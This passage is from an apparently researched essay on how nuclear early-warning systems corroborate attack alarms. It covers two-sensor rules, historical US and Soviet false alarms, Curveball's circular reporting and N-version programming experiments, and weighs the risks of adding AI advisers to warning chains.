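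| Country under attack | Missiles launched from | One sensor family | Two sensor families |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land | 20.25 (15–25.5) | 15.25 (8–22.5) |
| United States | Submarines | 3.25 (0–5.5) | About 0 (0–2.5) |
| Russia | Land | 16 (9–23) | 11 (2–20) |
| Russia | Submarines | About 0 (0–1) | About 0 (0–1) |

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack takes about a quarter of an American president's available time if the missiles are land-based, and all of it if they come from submarines. In the submarine case, a strict two-sensor rule would mean absorbing the first explosions before responding. Russia loses nothing by waiting in that case, but only because it has almost no time to begin with.

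These figures are rough. They all come from a study that Wallace, Crissey and Sennott published in the 1980s, and the ranges are wider than the five-minute difference between the two policies. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

Officers also need time to identify a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues estimate that this takes about 3.5 minutes on average, slightly longer than the entire 3.25-minute decision time for a submarine attack. If these durations follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones increasingly rare, about 40% of false alarms would still be unresolved after 3.25 minutes, and about 0.3% after 20.25 minutes.

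A second AI adviser could check the data much faster than radar could confirm a missile, perhaps in seconds, because it wouldn't have to wait for the missile to come into the radar's view. For the same reason, it would add no new observation of the missile.

American officials have argued for decades about whether a president should ever have to decide this fast. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, wanted to drop launch under attack from the war plan because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to confirm an attack on US missiles, but the option stayed in. President Reagan's later directive on nuclear war planning, which the National Security Archive also published, rejected relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but called for keeping Soviet planners uncertain about how the United States would respond. That policy also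 makes it hard for outsiders to know how much evidence a president would wait for.

### How the rule loosens in a crisis

The two-sensor standard seems to have applied mainly in calm periods. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of rapid launch, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning evidence that an enemy may be preparing to attack. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Blair saw a danger that severe tension could count as one confirmation and a false alarm from a single sensor as the other.

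An attack is more likely when tension is high, which justifies acting on less sensor evidence. But the "any two" formula gives a general judgement about the enemy's intentions the same weight as a radar track of an incoming missile. It also counts that judgement again with every new alarm. The judgement can stay positive for weeks, and throughout that time a single sensor is enough to satisfy the formula.

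This could happen several times in one crisis. US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis. From 1977 to 1983, according to figures Barrett and colleagues cite, American officers held 43 to 255 display conferences a year over possible threats. At those rates, a 30-day crisis would bring about four to 21 such alarms. Officers would resolve most of them within minutes, but each would start with one of its two confirmations already in place.

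Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs disabling its sensors and, during a nuclear crisis, would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. Taken literally, this means alarming intelligence and a failed satellite could together produce high confidence in an attack that no sensor had detected. Barrett's RAND paper describes a related hypothetical case in which a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields and orbital debris then destroys it. Its operators would have to decide within minutes whether the loss was an accident or part of an attack.

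Under a rule like Blair's, AI-written intelligence could supply one of the two confirmations. Suppose a language model summarises intercepted messages and wrongly describes routine troop movements as hostile. Analysts adopt the summary and raise the official estimate of the likelihood of an attack. Some days later, a satellite system registers sunlight as a launch. These two errors would then count as independent confirmations of an attack. The commanders might not know that AI had contributed, which is the indirect route that worries Shanahan.

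The pair would be weaker still if AI also helped to interpret the satellite data. A model given intelligence that points to an attack may be more likely to classify an unclear image as one. Both confirmations would then depend partly on the same intelligence, even though they appear to come from separate sources.

No public document shows that the current American rule works this way. Barrett and colleagues assume that the standard loosens in a crisis, and they base their model mainly on work from the 1980s and 1990s that used unclassified information and interviews. The Pentagon's handbook is newer, but it says only that intelligence can "further corroborate sensor data", which could mean that intelligence supplements two sensors or replaces one of them. The United States should settle which it means before any AI-assisted intelligence enters the warning process. It would be safer to let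 intelligence raise or lower confidence in an alarm but never count as one of the two required channels.

### Waiting for the explosions

The Soviet Union chose a much slower form of corroboration. Its leaders considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the country could expect to strike back after an attack. Geography was also a factor, because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders several minutes to decide. Adding satellites later did not change this much.

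The Soviet procedure had two stages. If a warning looked serious, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decide not to. From the early 1980s, the Soviet Union also prepared to launch while an attack was still under way, but the decision would still have depended on detecting explosions.

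Nuclear explosions are about the strongest corroboration of an attack there can be, because neither bad software nor a mistaken intelligence summary can produce them. But waiting for them means that the first weapons will already have landed. Soviet planners could accept this because they expected enough of their force to survive for them to retaliate. In one document that Podvig cites, the military assumed that only about 15% of its mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

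The Soviet system also handled lost contact more cautiously than the American crisis rule in Blair's account. A reserve command post that lost contact with the leadership could order a launch only if it also had the preliminary command and confirmation of nuclear explosions. Officials discussed letting this system launch automatically, but Podvig finds that it never operated in that mode.

Blair argued instead that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved, and Barrett and colleagues treat US and Russian procedures as roughly equivalent. Podvig's account of Soviet practice is more convincing because it explains what each command did and why the designers wanted it. But much of it rests on interviews and memoirs, and he agrees that launch on warning was technically possible.

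Russia's declared policy has since moved towards acting on warning. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use on receipt of "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. This was new in formal policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, although officials including President Putin had hinted at it before. The 2024 version, published in English by the Russian Foreign Ministry as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, keeps this condition and also allows nuclear use on reliable data of a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, provided that they cross the Russian border.

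Neither version defines "reliable" or requires more than one source. Podvig reads the wording as clearly allowing a launch based on early warning alone, but not as proof that Russia plans to respond that way. The vague language may be meant only to worry an attacker, and the geography that made the Soviet Union wait has not changed. Russia had four working early-warning satellites in January 2024 and apparently three in 2025, according to Podvig's blog, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*. The fewer satellites Russia has, the more likely it is that it would have to judge an alarm from radar data alone.

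### When software merges the sensors

China now has both the infrared satellites and the large warning radars needed for dual phenomenology. But Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably has no rule requiring it. They base this mostly on Chinese military and technical writing, which shows a strong interest in fast reactions and sensor fusion, the merging of data from several sensors into one verdict.

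Fusion can cancel out noise in individual sensors, keep working when one of them fails, and produce a verdict sooner. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help tell real attacks from false alarms, which would reduce the risk without slowing the response. But a merged verdict can hide whether the sensors agreed.

Suppose a sensor-fusion program reports an attack when the combined evidence multiplies the odds of one by at least 1,000. An infrared reading multiplies the odds by 10,000, but the radar detects nothing, which divides them by five. The combined factor is 2,000, so the program reports an attack. A two-sensor rule would have blocked the alarm because the radar had not confirmed it.

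If the program has judged both readings correctly, it makes better use of the evidence than the two-sensor rule. But if the infrared reading came from a fault the designers never considered, the factor of 10,000 is badly wrong, and the radar reading cannot outweigh it. Dual phenomenology gives up some accuracy in ordinary cases to protect against this kind of mistake. That is a good trade for a decision that could start a nuclear war, at least when there is time to wait for the second sensor.

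Other evidence also suggests that Chinese specialists worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which Chinese writers concentrated on missed warnings, unlike American military analysts. They also report that a senior Rocket Force researcher won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But in 2021, a Chinese expert writing in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

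All of this is indirect evidence about a secret system. Published research on fusion doesn't show what China has installed, and Richter and Tom say they cannot judge with high confidence whether a two-sensor rule exists. The US military is also seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). NORAD's Pathfinder already merges data from hundreds of sensors.

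An early-warning system can merge data from different sensors and still allow corroboration if it keeps a separate judgement based on each one. Richter and Tom suggest looking for signs of this in China, with one algorithm assessing only the satellite data, another assessing only the radar data, and the merged picture used as advice and not as the basis for a launch. They find few such signs in Chinese writing so far.

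## What false alarms and false confirmations show

Written rules show how much evidence commanders meant to demand, but false alarms show what they did when one channel reported an attack and another reported nothing.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a rocket body falling out of orbit triggered a false warning from one of three radars on the American west coast. The warning was of a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, the White House officer who distrusted launch under attack, was on the conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo named after the US nuclear war plan, he recalled hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in the defence secretary and the national security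 adviser, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

This is perhaps the clearest case on record of a second channel stopping an alarm from going higher. It also shows that a channel's own confidence is weak evidence that an alarm is real. A few weeks earlier, according to Odom, another radar system had reported a track with "high confidence". The track was accurate, but the object was space debris. An AI adviser's stated confidence has the same weakness, because it comes from the same channel people are trying to check.

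### Test data on live displays

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The press heard that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the failure.

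Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to President Carter that the sensors had contradicted NORAD's display, in a memo that survives with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. SAC and the Pentagon had direct lines from some of the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Brown stressed that both sets of sensors were working normally, which matters because a sensor that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only if it could have detected one.

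Brown wrote that officers had judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, probably because it measures from or to a different event. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Phillips wrote in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos had received an alert. Brown had better access to the facts than Phillips but also more reason to be reassuring.

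He concluded that the system corrects errors before they cascade dangerously. It did that day, but the correction depended on the sensors detecting no launches. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's objection that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made the alarm far more dangerous. Such a coincidence was plausible. By the late 1980s the warning centre was receiving data on up to 600 real missile launches a year, according to the journalist Canan. If launches were spread evenly, there would be about a 3% chance of one in any half-hour, and a crisis may well bring more. If a radar had correctly tracked a test missile while NORAD's computer showed a simulated attack, the radar data would have looked like confirmation.

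The Soviet Union had already made much the same mistake. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the Soviet system processed a calibration trajectory as a real missile.

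Engineers in two hostile countries had built these systems separately, and both allowed practice data to reach live displays. Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant software predicts such coincidences. Both groups faced the same hard problem of having to test a warning system that can't be switched off. The US Air Force, short of funds, had turned down NORAD's earlier request for a separate test computer. After the alarm it paid $16 million for a test centre away from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

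### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

SAC and the Pentagon received warning data through two feeds. One came directly from the infrared satellites and the radars that detect submarine-launched missiles. The other came from NORAD, which analysed the data from every sensor and sent them its results. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format it would have used for a real attack, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

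The timeline below draws mainly on Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, and on Hart and Goldwater. The account of the displays at 2:31 and 2:37 comes from a memo from Brown to Carter.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:21 | Pentagon display shows missiles classed as no threat, then clears within seconds |
| 2:25 | SAC display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds. SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
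| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With its display clear, SAC has the crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | Pentagon display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
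| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 2:57 | Threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The direct sensor feed never showed an attack. Hart and Goldwater's interviews indicate that every command post decided within minutes that the data was false, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes.

One reason is that the faulty display kept showing new attacks, each of which somebody had to dismiss, and another is that the officers apparently had no quick way to declare a display broken and ignore it. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident". That explanation is generous, because NORAD had already reported that no sensor had detected a launch. If it is correct, the duty officer escalated a false alarm in order to end it,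 and an aircraft took off as a result.

The sensors worked, but the fault was in a link that all the other command posts shared, so more satellites or radars would not have prevented it. NORAD's own screens were correct, but it had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. SAC's direct satellite feed exposed the error because it bypassed the link. This protection was only partial, because the radars that tracked land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display switched to showing 2,020 land-based missiles, SAC could check it against the satellite feed but had no radar feed of its own.

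Officers rejected the data for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. If the faulty chip had sent every post the same plausible attack data, only the first reason would have remained. A language model that misreads a situation will usually produce a coherent account of it, and if every commander receives that account, they will find no discrepancies between their versions. A direct view of the sensor data is therefore more important with AI in the link than it was in 1980.

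The crews started their engines because SAC's duty officer was following instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, SAC told its officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed under most conditions. According to Budura's paper, the new threshold for an alert was medium or high confidence from NORAD, or a detection on the direct feed. A single channel could still trigger the alert, but this threshold would have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June, because neither condition was met. NORAD also changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and installed a display of its outgoing messages.

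Those changes came too late for the false alarm of 6 June. NORAD had put its computers back into the 3 June configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Within about two minutes, SAC's crews were starting their engines again, although the same system had shown them a false attack three days earlier. This time a missile display conference resolved the alarm four minutes after the first display, but SAC kept its own alert going for another 13 minutes. NORAD was still analysing a smaller episode from 28 May when the chip failed again.

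Officials disagreed about how serious the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) assured the secretary of state that each alarm had lasted about three minutes and that the computer only worked like a burglar alarm. Three minutes roughly matches the first burst on SAC's display but leaves out the remaining half-hour of the incident. In 1985 GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

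Hart and Goldwater are probably right about a launch, which would have required several more decisions by people who already doubted the data. But precautions also carry risks, because the other side may see them. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, when reporters later asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet officers could mistake an American alert for preparation to attack and respond in kind, the official would not rule it out.

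### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, software at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But they couldn't see any missiles in the picture from the satellites. Petrov reported a false alarm. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

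In this case the software failed, and people who looked at data from the same satellites contradicted it. That is a weaker check than radar, because the same sunlight could have misled both the software and the people. Petrov also relied on general reasoning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, he did not believe the Americans would start a war with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. He could not be certain until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and hadn't.

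Podvig thinks the usual story, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. He finds no evidence that higher command centres were prepared to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity. At worst, he argues, the leadership would have issued the preliminary command, which could not launch anything, and then waited for explosions.

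This argument is partly persuasive, since the procedure Podvig describes did not depend on one officer's judgement. But his conclusion about what the General Staff would have done rests partly on a lack of evidence, and he says that documents on Soviet accidents barely exist. The military also took the incident seriously enough to set up a commission that reported to the defence minister.

Podvig's view that Soviet officers were hard to fool is supported by an episode from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. One divisional centre obeyed, and all the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig attributes part of this caution to experience, since operators knew that their equipment often failed. Users of a more reliable AI adviser would have less of that experience, so they might be slower to doubt it when it was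 wrong.

The 1995 alarm had a different cause, a Black Brant XII research rocket that Norway launched towards the North Pole on 25 January to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched from the site before and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

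President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a strike, to talk to his commanders. Many accounts treat this as the only time a leader has activated one in response to an alarm. Podvig doubts that it happened. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if he did use it, no account suggests that he issued the preliminary command.

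The Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from Norway. A second sensor able to detect it would have confirmed the launch and made the alarm more convincing. The missing evidence was about the rocket's purpose, which was explained in a letter. In a case like this, a corroboration requirement helps only if the second source provides evidence about whether the launch is hostile, not just whether missiles are flying.

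### How many alarms there were

Published counts of American alarms differ mainly because some include routine events. Of the 3,850 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, 3,703 concerned routine events such as a sensor changing position or a heat source that plainly posed no threat. The rest concerned possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. (Hart and Goldwater's total is 147, and Phillips gives 148.) These counts are consistent with the figures Barrett and colleagues cite for 1977 to 1983, which range from dozens to a few hundred conferences on possible threats a year.

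Not all of those alarms were errors. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise in March 1980, and that the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected real missiles, but it was unclear where they were going.

Sources also disagree about the number of threat assessment conferences in the period, though four is probably correct. Hart and Goldwater list four. GAO and Phillips list five because they include the incident of 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, describes the incident as contained below the level of a threat assessment conference, as does Budura's chronology.

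Such conferences also happened before 1979. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, recorded the third of 1978 on 21 June. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error at one radar system. Odom noted that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start because this radar was among the last in the warning sequence. A real attack should already have appeared on other sensors.

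The most useful count for judging AI advisers would be how often NORAD's computers or communications equipment sent out false information, but NORAD had no records of this before June 1980. It told Hart and Goldwater that this happened perhaps two or three times a year. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were both of this kind, and an error in an AI system that processes warning data would be too. The conference figures are a poor basis for estimating how often such an error would occur, because they mostly count satellite detections of heat.

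### When the second source was the first one again

In the American and Soviet alarms, people could find a channel that contradicted the warning, but before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the sources seemed to agree. US intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that nearly all the information about these factories had come from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

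Curveball had defected to Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed about a hundred reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but did not let the Americans question him until 2004. Analysts believed a few other sources supported his story. One had come through an Iraqi exile group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled him a fabricator in May 2002. But it failed to withdraw his report, which continued to count as support for Curveball.

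Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when a claim from one source reaches them by several routes and so looks like several claims. The commission found a related problem in the president's daily briefings, which repeated the same material under alarming headlines and gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

One independent channel did contradict Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall where he said trucks drove in and out of a building. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. The CIA did not formally withdraw his reporting until May 2004, more than four years after it began and more than a year after the invasion.

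Lack of time can't explain this failure, because the analysts had years and did worse than the officers who had six minutes in November 1979. The officers knew exactly which display came from NORAD and which came straight from the sensors, while the analysts knew much less about where their reports came from, partly because Germany was protecting its source. A rule that two AI advisers must agree would have the same weakness if both drew on a database that held a hundred reports from one man. To fix this, each adviser would have to list the original sources behind its assessment, and someone would have to count those sources instead of the reports.

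### One minute to decide

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the descending Tornado met them.

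A second channel should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's did not answer, probably because of a power failure. The battery could not easily check with units that had a wider view of the air traffic, because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and its links to them were poor. The crew believed they were under attack and fired after about a minute. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

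The crew treated the missing reply as confirmation of a threat. An enemy missile would not have replied, but neither would a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In November 1979, by contrast, officers knew that the satellites and radars were working, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack. A corroboration requirement needs an explicit rule that a channel that reports nothing counts as missing if it may have failed, so that it can neither confirm an attack nor rule one out.

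The case also shows why people resist such rules. If the radar track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. They had a machine's classification, almost no time and nobody to ask. Laboratory studies of automation bias have found that people often follow the machine in these conditions.

### How far these cases can be trusted

Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months ended without disaster, but this is weak evidence that the procedure was safe. A procedure that failed a third of the time would still get through four alarms without disaster about one time in five. And if any alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might have been no Senate report to count it in, so any record that survives will look reassuring.

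The record also overrepresents cases in which channels disagreed. A false alarm enters the record because something contradicted it, but when two channels agree on a mistake, it may leave no trace until events expose it. Curveball's fabrications became undeniable only after American troops had occupied Iraq and searched for the factories he had described. Case histories therefore probably understate how often supposedly separate channels are wrong together.

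Secrecy also hides some cases and obscures the details of others. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until decades later, and censors blacked out most of the memo that revealed it. Several false warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis stayed almost unknown for years. One dramatic American story is secondhand, and its date is uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski told him he had been a minute away from waking President Carter to report 2,200 incoming missiles when Odom called to cancel the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while other retellings place it on 3 June 1980.

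None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened during an acute crisis between the superpowers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. Tension was much higher when Petrov's alarm came, but he too thought an attack out of the blue unlikely. During a real confrontation, officers would have had less reason to doubt the warnings.

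No publicly known case involves a modern AI adviser in nuclear warning. The machines in these alarms displayed numbers, which people could compare with a radar feed. Unlike the analysts who explained away Curveball's wall, the machines could not explain away a discrepancy.

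## Experiments on separately written software

Mistakes that two channels share are often hard to see in case histories, but researchers can count them in experiments on computer programs because they know the right answer to every test. Most of this work concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run on the same inputs, and voting software takes the majority output.

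Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the 1970s. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. Some enthusiasts hoped that this would make careful development unnecessary. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. They also describe two earlier experiments in which the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed on it, which kept them from noticing any mistake the versions shared.

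### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson chose a program from a hypothetical missile-defence system. It reads up to 100 radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, then decides whether to allow the launch of an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version. The experimenters told them not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints.

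Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment, because a shared set might have filtered out mistakes the versions had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no outputs, nearly all of them intermediate results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million cases correspond to about 20 years of operation.

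Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail. Two programs failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the other 119.

If the failures had been independent, about 127 inputs would by chance have caused more than one version to fail, according to *Reliability via N-version programming*, a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data. The standard deviation of that number is about 11. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

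Versions written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. The correlation between their errors was 0.59.

Most pairs overlapped much less. The published counts imply that when one randomly chosen version failed, another failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. If all the versions had been equally reliable, that would be an error correlation of roughly 0.02, far below the 0.25 to 0.4 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models. Yet joint failures were still about 36 times as common as independence predicts. This is because, in the formula for false agreement, correlation between two channels with the same low error rate causes more joint errors than chance does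 once r exceeds that rate, which here was only 0.0007. The more reliable the advisers are, the less correlation is needed to remove most of the benefit of having two.

### Why strangers made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. One shared fault was in the check for whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student tested for only one of the two values. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

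Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so they gave different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on both points. The students had misunderstood some geometry and some numerical analysis. In a questionnaire, they gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

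Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code and found two reasons why separately written programs failed on the same inputs. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent logical errors in a hard part of the problem. In others, the errors looked different but made the programs fail together, because some unusual inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard inputs had predicted this kind of overlap. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would not have removed much of it.

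Bishop adds another cause, the structure of the program. Suppose the program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions is true. If a version calculates one condition wrongly, its output is still correct whenever another condition is true. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs in every version. If that is 10% of inputs, unrelated errors in different versions will coincide in the output ten times as often as one would expect from their visible failure rates. The launch program contains many such steps, so Bishop suspects that it may be close to a worst case.

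AI advisers that give a one-word verdict could have the same problem. Suppose one misreads a radar track and the other misreads an intercepted message. On most days, other evidence clearly shows that no attack is under way, so both advisers still give the right verdict and their errors stay hidden. The errors surface together when the other evidence is ambiguous, which is also when the leader most needs the second opinion.

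### The dispute over method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. They described the method as a disciplined process with strict rules for isolating teams and communicating with them, and said the 1986 experiment had instead measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They also objected that a six-page specification left little room for diversity.

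Their main evidence was a flight-control experiment at UCLA, in which two-person teams wrote six versions of a program, each in a different programming language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing and inspection found 11 more faults, including one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that this was the wrong thing to count. A vote fails when several versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. The UCLA group had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its versions failed independently. NASA had since run a 20-version experiment at four universities, with a method close to UCLA's and with Kelly on the team. Its researchers also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

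They also questioned how diverse the UCLA versions were. The 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms. The teams had to calculate the same intermediate values so that the voter could compare them, and the UCLA group proposed a rule against programmers adding internal variables. Anyone comparing the reasoning of two AI advisers will face a similar tradeoff, because a common template makes it easier to see where they differ but may also lead them to reason in the same way.

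Joseph's sharpest objection was to the definition of failure. A majority vote gives a wrong answer only if most versions produce the same wrong answer. If they produce different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system gives no output. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no output is also a failure. That is true of a flight-control computer but less true of a missile launch, where disagreement means that nobody launches. Even so, the 1986 results stayed the same when a colleague repeated the voting separately for each output.

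That is unsurprising, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Two advisers that report only "attack" or "no attack" will agree whenever both are wrong. If each must also state how many missiles there are and where they came from, advisers that are wrong for different reasons have more chances to contradict each other.

Knight and Leveson were right about independence, but later evidence supports their critics on the value of method. Bishop describes a flight-control experiment by Lyu's group that used a better specification process and much heavier testing. After the first round of acceptance tests, seven of the 12 versions had no known faults, and voting among three versions reduced failures about 13-fold on average. After the second round, 11 had no known faults, so the voter had almost nothing left to correct. Bishop concludes that diversity inspires most confidence when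 the individual programs are already unlikely to be faulty. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation between faults a debatable topic.

Both sides could accept that voting usually helps, but far less than it would if the versions failed independently. In the 1986 data, three-version voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, about a 19-fold improvement when calculated from the exact counts. Independent failures would have given an improvement of more than 600-fold. For NASA's 20 versions, Knight and Leveson's figures imply a 30-fold improvement, but Bishop reports an unbiased estimate of 4-fold. The benefit also varied widely among the possible trios of NASA versions. At least 60% of the trios corrected every failure, while a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

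### Thousands of programs instead of dozens

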